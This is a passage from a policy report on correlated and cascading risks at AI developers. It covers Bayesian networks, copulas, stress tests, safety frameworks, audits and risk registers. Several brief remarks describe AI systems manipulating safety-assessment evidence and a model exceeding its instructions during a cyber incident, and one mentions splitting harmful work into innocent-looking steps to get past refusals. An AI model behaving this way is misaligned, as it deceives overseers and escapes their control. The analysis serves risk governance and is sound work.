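Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, doubt that fault trees are enough for AI models. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators and breakers with known failure rates, but they can't divide a neural network that way, and a capable model may fail in a way the tree omits. This is a good reason not to rely on a fault tree of the model, but a weaker objection to a fault tree of the company, whose teams and budgets are separate, identifiable parts.

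### A Bayesian network for the fictional developer

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events joined by arrows, with a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it. The fictional developer's network has four events, with arrows from strain to failures of testing, monitoring and incident response. The analyst must supply seven numbers, which are the 0.2 probability of strain and each safeguard's failure rate with strain (0.20) and without it (0.02). Without the assumption that the safeguards fail independently within each type of year, the analyst would need 15.

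When the company learns something new, an analyst can enter it and recalculate the other probabilities. If testing has just failed, Bayes' rule gives the figures shown earlier. The probability of strain rises from 0.20 to 0.2 × 0.20 / 0.056 = 0.71, and the probability of a monitoring failure rises from 0.056 to 0.71 × 0.20 + 0.29 × 0.02 = 0.149. If the finance chief then confirms that the company is under strain, the probability of a monitoring failure rises to 0.20. After that, news about testing doesn't change this probability, because testing was relevant only as evidence about the company's finances.

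The reason testing stops also matters. If managers deliberately switch it off for a week to move offices, the probability of strain stays at 0.2 and that of a monitoring failure stays at 0.056. An analyst who entered this as an ordinary failure would overestimate both. To avoid this, the analyst can remove the arrow from strain to testing before entering the interruption, since strain didn't cause it.

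Modeling a cascade requires one more arrow in the diagram, from testing to the incident team. Suppose a testing failure leaves the incident team overworked and doubles its failure rate, to 0.04 in normal years and 0.40 in strained ones. The probability that all three safeguards fail also doubles, from 0.0016 to 0.0032. But the incident team's overall failure rate rises only from 0.056 to 0.064, because testing usually works, so the change would be hard to see in the team's own record.

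The network's arrows can't form a loop, so it can't directly show an incident leading to lost revenue and the lost revenue leading to another incident. Analysts get around this by repeating the network for each quarter, so that an incident in one quarter points to strain in the next. The probability tables also grow quickly. An event with five possible causes needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination of causes, and nobody at the company will have seen most of those combinations.

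### Copulas and failures in the extremes

The network represents strain as either present or absent. A statistician might instead treat each safeguard's condition as a continuous scale and count its worst 5% of years as failures. A copula is a formula that links these scales. It takes the probability of each of two failures and returns the probability that both occur, so the analyst can keep each team's estimate and choose the dependence separately.

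The Clayton copula is one of the simplest. With its parameter set to 1, two failures with probabilities u and v coincide with probability

C(u, v) = 1 / (1/u + 1/v − 1)

If each failure has a 5% probability, both occur with probability 1/(20 + 20 − 1) = 1/39, or 2.6%, compared with 0.25% if they were independent. If each has a 1% probability, both occur with probability 1/199, or 0.5%, compared with 0.01% under independence. Making each failure five times rarer therefore makes the joint failure only about five times rarer, rather than 25 times rarer as it would be under independence. However rare the failures are, if one happens, the other has about a 50% chance of happening too. This is tail dependence, the tendency of extreme outcomes to occur together even when ordinary ones are only loosely related.

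The Gaussian copula, which comes from the bell-shaped normal distribution, has no tail dependence unless the correlation is perfect. The table compares it, at a correlation of 0.5, with a Clayton copula that has the same overall strength of association. In both, if two years are picked at random, there is a two-thirds chance that the year that was worse for one safeguard was also worse for the other.

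| Probability of each failure | Both, if independent | Both, Gaussian copula | Both, Clayton copula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.13% | 0.50% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.005% | 0.050% |

The chance of a second failure after the first falls from 24% in the top row to about 5% in the bottom row with the Gaussian copula, but stays near 50% with the Clayton copula.

The difference became notorious in the financial crisis of 2008. In 2000, the quantitative analyst David Li proposed using the Gaussian copula to estimate how likely borrowers were to default together, and banks and rating agencies adopted it widely. Banks pooled mortgage bonds and sold the income in slices. The safest slices lost money only if a large part of the pool defaulted at once, so their ratings relied heavily on the assumed dependence between defaults. When house prices fell across the United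 States, borrowers defaulted together far more often than the models had implied.

The choice of copula was only part of the problem. Lenders had made many loans that borrowers could never repay, and analysts had estimated correlations largely from years in which house prices rose. A Clayton copula fitted to those years might also have been too optimistic. An AI developer would repeat the analysts' mistake if it measured dependence from its records of 2026, when money was plentiful.

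A parameter of 1 is also a strong assumption. A Clayton parameter of only about 0.175 reproduces the fictional developer's 0.0083 probability that testing and monitoring both fail. A Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.29 fits that figure equally well. Both copulas put the probability of a triple failure at about 0.0020, reasonably close to the true 0.0016. But for two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 years, the Clayton copula gives a joint probability about 3.5 times as high as the Gaussian does. An analyst can't tell from data on fairly common failures which copula is right for rare ones.

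### The square-root rule in insurance

Insurance regulators need a method that thousands of companies can apply in the same way. Under the European Union's rules, known as Solvency II, an insurer using the standard formula calculates a capital charge for each kind of risk. The charge is roughly the loss that it would exceed only once in 200 years. The insurer then combines the charges with a square-root rule. For charges of 60, 40 and 30, and the same correlation r between each pair, the total is

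√(60² + 40² + 30² + 2r(60 × 40 + 60 × 30 + 40 × 30))

This comes to 78 if r is 0, 107 if r is 0.5, and 130, the plain sum, if r is 1. When r is below 1, the total is less than the sum because the worst years for different risks don't usually coincide. Regulators based the correlations partly on data and partly on judgement, and mostly chose round numbers such as 0.25 and 0.5.

An AI developer could use the rule to decide how much cash to keep in reserve. Suppose a bad year could cost it $60 million in lawsuits, $40 million in lost sales and $30 million in computing it must pay for but can't use. If these losses were unrelated, $78 million would be a reasonable reserve. But one serious incident could cause all three, which would leave the company $52 million short. The shortfall would strain its finances just after an incident, when it most needs its safeguards.

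The rule works much less well for harm to other people, because its total can never exceed the sum of the charges and so can't represent harms that multiply. In the earlier example, the theft of a model's weights and a breakdown in monitoring each cause 10 units of harm alone but 1,000 together, while the square-root rule gives at most 20. The rule is also exact only for the normal distribution and a few related ones, so even for money it can understate how often extreme losses coincide.

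### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

In a stress test, a company assumes that several bad things have already happened and works out whether it would cope. It doesn't need to know how likely they are. In early 2009, American regulators asked the 19 largest bank holding companies how they would fare in a deeper recession, and found that ten needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital. The exercise helped restore confidence in the banks, but its harsher scenario assumed average unemployment of 8.9% that year, and the actual figure was 9.3%.

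The developer in this report's opening example, which cut its testing team from twelve people to seven, could do a stress test in an afternoon. Suppose a full round of tests takes twelve people six weeks, or 72 person-weeks of work. Seven people would need just over ten weeks. If an incident takes two of them away for three weeks, the round would take about eleven. The release plan allows only six weeks, and by then the team would have finished half the tests. The managers can decide in advance whether they would delay the release by five weeks, and check whether the company has the cash to do so.

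In a reverse stress test, managers start with a disaster, such as the release of a model that criminals use for a month before anyone notices, and look for the smallest set of events that would cause it. They might find that two resignations, a release date promised to investors and an incident that occupies the monitoring team would be enough. Each may already have happened separately. British financial regulators began requiring reverse stress tests after the 2008 crisis, partly because managers running ordinary stress tests tend to choose scenarios that their company would survive.

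The same reasoning helps when nobody can estimate the failure rate in strained years well. The fictional developer's board accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a problem gets past all three safeguards. If one year in five is strained and each safeguard fails 2% of the time in a normal year, the company exceeds that limit once each safeguard's failure rate in strained years passes 17%. The heads of the three teams may not know whether the true rate is 5% or 10%, but they may still be able to say whether cuts would make them miss more than one serious problem in six.

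Neither kind of test shows which scenario to fund first, because a very unlikely scenario can look as urgent as a likely one. Managers may also assume that staff will stop a test when an alert goes off, but OpenAI's on-call staff did not do so in June 2026.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI models

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment have adapted the nuclear industry's approach into a workbook for AI assessors. The workbook divides an AI system and its surroundings into four categories: the system's capabilities, expert knowledge and affordances (such as access to tools and the internet), and the parts of the world it could harm. For each item, assessors write scenarios that lead from the system to a harm. They rate the harm on a six-step scale, from at least one death to at least 500 million, and the likelihood on a scale where each step is generally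 ten times the one below. A table converts the two ratings into a risk level from 0 to 9.

The scheme accounts for interactions between risks in two ways. In a "second-order" assessment, assessors go through the items in pairs and ask whether two together allow a harm that neither would alone. The scheme's ten broad groups make 45 pairs. Assessors can also apply 26 "propagation operators", named ways for a risk to spread or grow. "Compounding", for instance, covers harms that appear only when another problem also occurs, and "correlation" covers harms that no single test reveals but that emerge when many copies of a system make the same decision. The standard assessment that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend includes the pairwise step but leaves out the operators.

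The operators help assessors imagine scenarios but don't quantify them. An assessor who decides that "compounding" applies still has to guess how much it raises the likelihood. The final report card shows the highest risk level among the scenarios and doesn't combine their probabilities, so ten scenarios at level 6 produce the same headline figure as one. This keeps the worst risk visible but doesn't help a board judge the total risk.

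The wide bands avoid false precision, but they can also hide dependence. The fictional developer's true figure is once in 620 years, while assuming independence gives once in 5,700 years. This ninefold error shifts the figure by only one likelihood band. Correcting it raises the risk level from 6 to 7 for a harm of at least 3.5 million deaths, but leaves the level at 8 for a harm of at least 500 million deaths.

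Assessors record details such as the system's version, intended uses and guardrails, but the form has no field for the developer's cash or staff numbers. The "economic effect" operator covers damage to the economy, not pressure on the company. Assessors could still record an assumption that the safeguards will keep their funding, since the method requires them to document their assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues mostly leave Bayesian networks, and failures shared by several AI systems, to future work. When they described the workbook, it was still an early version, and they had not yet published a full assessment of a real model.

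### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has taken quantification further in one domain, cyberattacks that misuse AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of particular attacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. Each is a Bayesian network that estimates yearly economic damage from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.

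The researchers first estimated each factor for a world where AI gives attackers no real help. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task in one of two public hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts provided estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts provided them for the rest. A computer drew thousands of possible values from these estimates to produce a range for the total damage. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase.

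This approach captures an interaction that a capability test would miss. One improvement in AI can raise all four factors, and the factors multiply. If each rises by 20%, the expected damage rises by 107%, rather than the 80% found by adding the increases. Murray and colleagues avoided a detailed tree of every attack step, partly because experts would have had to estimate too many conditional probabilities from too little data. They instead asked for one probability for each broad stage, even where an attacker repeats the same technique and finds it easier the second time.

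The models don't include the developer's finances. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use all of the AI system's dangerous abilities, either because they have bypassed the safeguards or because they have modified a model that anyone can download. Financial strain does its damage by weakening safeguards, so in these models that damage has already happened. To include finances, an analyst would have to add new parts before the attack, such as a network like the fictional developer's.

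A model that turns out to be better at hacking than anyone expected could also raise the damage in most of the nine scenarios in the same year. The average total damage is still the sum of the nine averages, at least if the scenarios don't overlap, but the worst years would be much worse than if the scenarios were unrelated.

### Accumulation risk in AI insurance

Insurers call this accumulation risk: the danger that one event leads many customers to claim at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, examine it for AI agents. They report that more than 80% of deployments depend on just three providers of underlying models, so a single defect could cause losses at thousands of companies. (Several of Trout's co-authors also work for insurers.)

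Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the claims are independent, it can expect ten a year, and a year with at least 20 will occur less than once in 200 years. Now suppose 800 of those customers rely on three providers in equal numbers, and half of each one's risk comes from faults that affect everyone who uses the same provider. The insurer still expects ten claims a year on average, so a premium based on average losses would look adequate until a shared fault caused at least 267 claims at once, which would happen about once in 67 years.

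Trout and colleagues want insurers to track which models their customers use and to commission catastrophe scenarios, as insurers already do for hurricanes. Until insurers do this, Trout and colleagues suggest excluding some losses that begin at a model provider. This protects the insurer but leaves the loss with the customer, who may try to recover it from the provider. The provider could therefore face its largest claims in the same year that it loses its customers.

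In their worst case, a catastrophe causes about $100 billion in direct damage and insurers then suddenly withdraw their cover. This cascade could cost several trillion dollars of economic output, a figure meant as a warning rather than a forecast. They compare it with the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when insurers suddenly withdrew cover for terrorism, which held up construction and air travel.

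This work treats company finances mainly as something for insurance to protect. Its pricing recommendations cover test scores, system design, safeguards and how much a customer uses the system, but not the provider's cash position. There are precedents for using it, since lenders and bond insurers routinely examine a company's accounts. An insurer could ask a provider for its cash reserves and safety staffing each quarter and charge more when both fell.

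### The objection of false precision

Almost no data exist on how often safeguards at AI developers fail together, so any estimate rests mainly on judgement. If the fictional developer's failure rates rise by 12% under strain, about the largest effect in the injury studies, all three safeguards fail together once in 116,000 years, but if the rates rise tenfold, this happens once in 620 years. A board paper that gave only one of these figures would be misleading.

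A bad estimate can also do more harm than admitting ignorance. People remember the figure but forget the assumptions behind it, and a manager who wants to release a model can adjust the inputs until the result is acceptable. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to tell very small probabilities apart, that two teams may not reach the same estimate, and that assessors with the wrong incentives could seriously distort the results.

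Using language models as experts may make the problem worse. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts were less uncertain than the human ones, especially about more capable AI systems. Evidence about those systems is the most limited, so the narrower ranges probably reflect overconfidence. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact results for decisions at this stage.

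Researchers publish these estimates anyway because specific numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may have very different numbers in mind. Leaving dependence out of the calculation is also an assumption, because it treats the risks as independent.

Rough estimates are also enough for some decisions. Suppose the fictional developer can afford either to halve its failure rates in normal years or to halve the chance of strain. If strain exactly doubles each safeguard's failure rate, both options reduce the chance of a triple failure by 29%. If it more than doubles the rate, preventing strain is better, and if it less than doubles it, improving the safeguards in normal years is better. The board would therefore make the same choice whether the increase was fivefold or tenfold. But the accident studies mostly point to increases well below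 double, while Texas City suggests that severe cuts can do much more, so it's unclear whether strain would even double the rate.

A company can avoid some estimates by setting firm rules. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine probabilities with fixed requirements for outcomes they consider unacceptable. The researchers think strong guarantees about an AI model's behaviour are not yet possible because nobody understands its inner workings well enough. But a company doesn't need that understanding to enforce a rule that no model goes on sale until a full testing team has finished its work.

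No developer will see enough triple failures to measure how often they happen, but it could count the minor problems that both testing and monitoring missed. With 1,000 minor problems a year, the fictional developer would expect fewer than one such double miss in a normal year and about 40 in a strained one, a difference it would notice without any statistics. The rates for minor problems might not hold for serious ones, and the developer would have to start counting before its first strained year.

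## What safety frameworks and laws ask about interacting risks

A developer can choose whether to draw a causal map or run a stress test, but its own safety framework and a few laws set the minimum it has to examine. Most of these documents deal with one danger at a time. This section compares them on three points: whether they require analysis across risk domains, whether they cover the company's own finances, staffing and culture, and whether they call for a judgement on the total risk. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes furthest overall. None of the documents compared here addresses how a shortage of money would affect several safeguards at once.

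The laws resemble the frameworks because lawmakers built on them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, 11 other companies followed, and these frameworks became a foundation for legislation in California, New York and the EU.

### The provisions side by side

Most quotations in the table come from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which quotes twelve companies' frameworks and related rules. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe the versions in force in December 2025, and Anthropic's policy dates from July 2026. California and New York share a row because New York amended its law to follow California's closely.

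| Document | Analysis across domains | The company's own condition | Judgement on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | Partly: automated AI research could speed up "all of the threats listed above" | Partly: an officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" | Yes, but with no limit on the total |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Not required: a threat model "for each Tracked Category" | Decision-making bodies, but not finances | Implicit: safeguards must minimise "the associated risk" of each capability |
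| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | Not required: separate thresholds for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Decision-making bodies, but not finances | Implicit |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Partly: compounding and cascading are features of systemic risk, but companies set tiers "for each identified systemic risk" | Staff, budgets, computing and risk culture, but not solvency | Yes, as well as a judgement on each risk |
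| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Not required: thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" | Internal governance, but not finances | Not required |

Companies sign the EU code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code requires a signatory's management to oversee whether the people responsible for managing risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power. The developer that cut its testing team from twelve people to seven might well fall short of this, since seven people could not finish testing the new model in time. But the code doesn't require developers to check whether the next cut would affect testing, monitoring and incident response together.

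A signatory also has to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the margin should allow for changes in the model after the assessment, weaknesses in the tests, and safeguards that someone gets around or switches off. A company could reasonably count a hiring freeze as a threat to its safeguards and widen the margin. But Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' thresholds often include no margin.

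Under California's law, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition can cover an incident with several causes, but the law doesn't require a developer to look for them. A company's finances matter only because the law's fuller duties apply to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A developer whose sales collapsed could therefore escape those duties just as its safeguards came under the most strain. This is unlikely for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose revenues are far above $500 million, but it could matter for a smaller developer.

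### Anthropic's policy and its risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a public risk report every three to six months. For each threat, the company must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy gives no method for combining the separate estimates and sets no limit on total risk.

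The policy covers one important cascade. It treats automated AI research as a threat partly because faster research could bring on the other dangers very quickly. It also warns that by the time research is automated, AI systems may be producing much of the evidence in the company's safety assessments, and that they could manipulate it. Automated research could therefore increase the danger and make the assessments less reliable.

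Anthropic might have to disclose cuts to safety work under a different rule. It promises to keep the safeguards it describes in a risk report or report noteworthy changes to them, including temporary ones. If a hiring freeze left nobody to read monitoring alerts for a month, the company would have to disclose the lapse if it considered it noteworthy, but outsiders might not hear about it until the next report, up to six months later. A cut that left every described safeguard nominally in place might never be reported.

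The word "overall" can also refer to all the evidence about one threat rather than the total risk from all threats. For example, the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has its own section called "Overall assessment of risk", and Anthropic's February report has a section with the same title in its chapter on automated research.

Evidence from one risk domain did affect a developer's judgement about another. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). That is the right response to an incident that involved both hacking ability and a model's willingness to exceed its instructions, because treating it only as a cybersecurity matter would have left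 the misalignment estimate too low.

It is less clear whether anyone outside Anthropic could enforce these promises. The company says it handles legal requirements such as California's in separate compliance documents. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, argues that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under its law. If the overall risk assessment appears only in the voluntary policy, the state may have no power to require it.

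### How developers could judge the total

Most developers decide about each risk separately. Ziosi and colleagues report that under some frameworks, reaching a capability threshold stops a release, while others set a series of thresholds, each requiring stronger safeguards than the last. Methods for combining the risks and criteria for accepting the total are "often absent or left implicit".

The simplest way to combine risk ratings is to take the highest one, as the workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues does. OpenAI did the same in 2024, when it gave GPT-4o an overall rating equal to its worst rating across four categories. Suppose a model scores 2 out of 5 for biological risk, 3 for cyber risk and 2 for loss of control. Its overall score is 3, and the next version's overall score is also 3 even if it scores 3 in every category.

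A company could instead add the scores, giving more weight to the worst harms. In the same example, the sum would rise from 7 to 9. But adding scores assumes the harms are comparable, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt that one scale can cover deaths from a weapon, economic losses from hacking, and a gradual loss of public trust. A sum also leaves out the interaction that matters most for the fictional developer, because the three scores would be the same whether separate teams or one overstretched team protected against those dangers.

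Older industries sometimes allow trade-offs under the principle of "globally at least equivalent", which permits a higher risk in one place if the organisation achieves at least as large a reduction elsewhere. Suppose a new model raises a developer's yearly risk of a cyber catastrophe from 0.4% to 0.6%, while better security cuts the risk of a catastrophe from stolen weights from 0.5% to 0.2%. If the two never coincide, the total falls from 0.9% to 0.8%, and the developer could accept the new model. But the trade-off holds only while the developer keeps funding the better security. If a hiring freeze undoes the improvement a year later and the new model is still on sale, the total rises to 1.1%.

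Ziosi and colleagues also ask whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable, but they leave the question open. A company could sensibly answer yes and also limit the total risk. Limits on individual risks would prevent it from offsetting a dangerous biological capability with better cybersecurity, and a limit on the total would prevent it from accepting a dozen risks that each fall just below their limits. The company would still need one of the methods for dependent risks to estimate the total.

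### Auditing the whole company

An outside auditor could find connections that a company's own teams miss, but only if the audit is broad enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and that they treat the company as the main unit of analysis. An audit of one model or process can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. The paper calls this an abstraction error and describes four forms of it.

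An audit can miss risks if it examines only a developer's most visible product. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. An auditor who tested only the public version of Claude could have found the filters working and missed the gap.

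An audit can also go out of date. If staff give a model a new tool or loosen a filter after the audit, the model may behave differently even though nobody has retrained it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. The fictional developer's auditor could, for example, state that the conclusions assume a full testing team.

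In other cases, components that are safe separately are unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single conversation may still help with an attack when software splits the work into many innocent-looking steps. Conversely, strong controls may make a dangerous model reasonably safe to use. An auditor therefore has to examine the model and the controls together to judge whether the system is safe.

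The last error is to check security at the wrong boundary. A company may protect its public service well but leave its training systems exposed. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without the public service's safeguards. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

The choice between examining a model and examining a company has already made a practical difference. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that it did not consider the threshold met by its newest released model, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the first is about the company's progress and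 the second is about one model. But Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses this threshold. It isn't obvious whether a finding about the company's future progress would trigger that requirement.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a developer's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance, which includes who is responsible for what, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff have got used to cutting corners. An auditor who interviewed the heads of testing, monitoring and incident response might well find that all three expected the same hiring freeze. But the proposal doesn't list cash or debt among the things to examine in these areas, so an auditor could follow it and learn about the freeze without asking what caused it.

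Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first, which they recommend for frontier AI in general, is an audit of one system that typically lasts a few weeks. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, takes months and covers company practices more broadly. At the two highest levels, auditors would look for deliberate deception, but nobody yet has the technology or organisation to do this. Questions about shared budgets would fit into the second level.

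Current outside reviews are much narrower. METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." That was a useful check on one argument, though the conclusion could still be correct. Anthropic's policy lets it give different sections to different reviewers, as long as somebody reviews each one, so every section could pass without any outsider having read them all. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, but according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report.

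An auditor paid by the developer also depends on the developer's finances. The auditor's fees come out of the same budget as the safeguards, and a developer short of money may look for a cheaper or friendlier auditor. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose these financial relationships and suggest looking urgently for other ways to pay them.

Another approach would model AI safety rules on financial reporting law. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Many companies also need an outside auditor to verify that assessment. *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, proposes similar rules for the most important AI safety controls. Managers of public companies would then be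 answerable for whether monitoring worked throughout the year. But an auditor could confirm that each control worked without asking whether they would all fail together in a bad year.

Under American securities law, safety and financial risks already appear in the same document. According to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, Anthropic's prospectus lists weapons misuse, agents that act without permission, insurers that may refuse to cover catastrophes, scarce computing power and dependence on a limited number of customers. This kind of list shows investors how they could lose money, but it doesn't require the company to work out whether losing a large customer would weaken its protection against weapons misuse.

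### How bank supervisors examine a whole firm

Bank supervision shows what a broader duty might involve. American examiners score a bank from 1 to 5 on each of six areas, which are its capital, the quality of its loans and other assets, its management, its earnings, its access to cash, and its sensitivity to changes in interest rates and other market prices. They also give the bank an overall score, which they decide by judgement rather than by averaging the six. They can therefore rate a bank poorly if its weaknesses make one another worse, even when each area is acceptable on its own.

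Financial trouble also triggers action before a bank fails. Under a 1991 law, a bank whose capital falls below a set level must submit a plan to restore it and faces limits on its growth. If its capital nearly runs out, supervisors normally have to close it or put it under outside control within 90 days. An equivalent rule for an AI developer would restrict its releases when its cash fell below a set level, regardless of how its latest model had scored in tests.

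Supervisors had all these powers but failed to prevent the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The bank had bought long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its deposits exceeded the government insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies that knew one another and were using up their cash. Each problem was visible by itself, but when the bank announced a loss on its bonds, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had been too slow to make it fix the ones they had identified; the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed.

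A critic could also object that banks are a special case, because supervisors want to prevent bank insolvency itself, whereas an AI developer's insolvency would be only one possible cause of harm. Oil and gas regulation is a closer match. After the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit a safety case covering the whole installation and how the company manages it. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the EU added a requirement, which Britain adopted while still a member, that authorities consider an applicant's finances before granting a licence, including whether it could pay for a major accident. This rule addresses the judgment-proof problem more directly than it addresses cuts to maintenance, but it shows that safety regulation can cover a company's finances.

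New York may be well placed to borrow methods from bank supervision, because its AI oversight office is inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The RAISE Act doesn't instruct the office to examine an AI developer's solvency, but other staff in the department already do this for the firms they supervise.

### The case for narrower duties

Developers have reasonable grounds to resist a general duty to assess interactions. A capability test gives a fairly clear result, but two honest people's estimates of the total risk could differ by a factor of ten. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026 and says it "has proven difficult to operationalize". A threshold for the combined risk from every model, safeguard and budget would be even harder to put into practice.

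Narrow duties are also easier to enforce. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but has to prove it in court. It would be much harder to prove that a company had thought too little about how its risks interact than that it failed to publish a framework or report an incident on time, which is fairly easy to prove. A developer could satisfy a vague duty with a few pages of generalities, which people might take as a sign that it had done the analysis. A company might also avoid writing down an honest estimate of its total risk if lawyers could use it in a lawsuit.

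In discussing Anthropic's decision to replace firm promises with more flexible ones, GovAI says it thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments a company won't follow in practice. A law that required more than anyone knows how to do could produce the same kind of empty promise.

Confidentiality is also a serious concern. Banks have to keep their supervisory ratings secret, partly because news of a poor rating could cause a bank run. If a regulator announced that an AI developer was under financial strain, customers and security engineers might leave, which would make the strain worse. This is a good argument against publishing such findings, but a weaker one against giving the information to a regulator privately. Anthropic has already disclosed its revenue, losses and cash reserves in the prospectus for its share sale, but it isn't required to publish how many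 people work on testing, monitoring and incident response, or how much it spends on this work.

Some developers accept fairly broad duties in principle. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before training a new frontier model or using one internally. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei also wants independent audits, outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and regulators who can block training or a release. The assessment would reveal some interacting risks, since a fault in monitoring can hide a fault in alignment, but it would not cover a company's finances.

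Amodei announced at the same time that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. A regulator could verify a staffing change like that from personnel records, without estimating probabilities. So the argument that broad duties are too vague to enforce applies much more to a judgement on total risk than to a requirement to report when safety teams lose staff.

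## How to add interaction analysis to a developer's risk assessment

A developer can study how its risks interact before any law requires it, by adding a few steps to its existing risk assessment. Koessler and Schuett identify these interactions as a gap in their own review. They note that companies expecting financial difficulties "may be tempted to reduce their safety efforts", and that a full understanding of catastrophic risk may have to include compound and cascading risks, but they don't set out a method for assessing them.

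Parts of a method already exist. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes a detailed risk register and rules that tie warning indicators to required safeguards, and Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to compare parts of an AI system in pairs. The procedure below combines such proposals with inferences from the evidence on financial strain. Nobody has tested the whole procedure at an AI developer.

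| Usual stage | Added step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | List states of the business, such as low cash, as risks | Inference; Koessler and Schuett call only for considering all types of risk |
| Identification | Record what each entry depends on and what it feeds | Inference from common-cause analysis in nuclear engineering |
| Analysis | Screen pairs of entries | Wisakanto and colleagues for AI systems; inference for companies |
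| Analysis | Map the few serious chains | Koessler and Schuett |
| Analysis | Put rough numbers on the chains, or stress-test them | Wisakanto and colleagues for the numbers; bank supervision for the stress tests |
| Evaluation | Judge the total risk in normal and strained years | Established practice for the total, according to Ziosi and colleagues; inference for the split |
| After evaluation | Set triggers and name who acts on them | *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for model capabilities; inference for cash and staff |
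| After evaluation | Review the register after incidents | Brundage and colleagues for outside audits; inference for the register |

The company should follow these steps before it trains a model and again before it releases it. In a survey of 51 experts cited by Koessler and Schuett, 98% wanted risk assessments before deployment and 94% also wanted them before training. An earlier assessment leaves the company more options. The developer that cut its testers in April could do little in May except delay its June release, but before training began it could still have hired people.

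### Business states in the risk register

European nuclear researchers have proposed widening their own assessments in a similar way. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of their project describes an "extended" assessment that covers every reactor and spent-fuel store on a site, hazards that occur together, and how the reactors depend on one another.

An AI developer would add business states to its risk register. These are company conditions that could weaken a safeguard, such as having less than a year's cash, a hiring freeze, or a release date that executives have promised to investors. Staff should add a business state only if they can name a safeguard it would weaken, so that the register doesn't become a list of everything wrong with the company.

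*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests recording each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, the indicators to watch, the state of the safeguards, and a plan of action. None of those fields connects one entry to another, so the register needs two more columns. A short version for the fictional developer might look like this:

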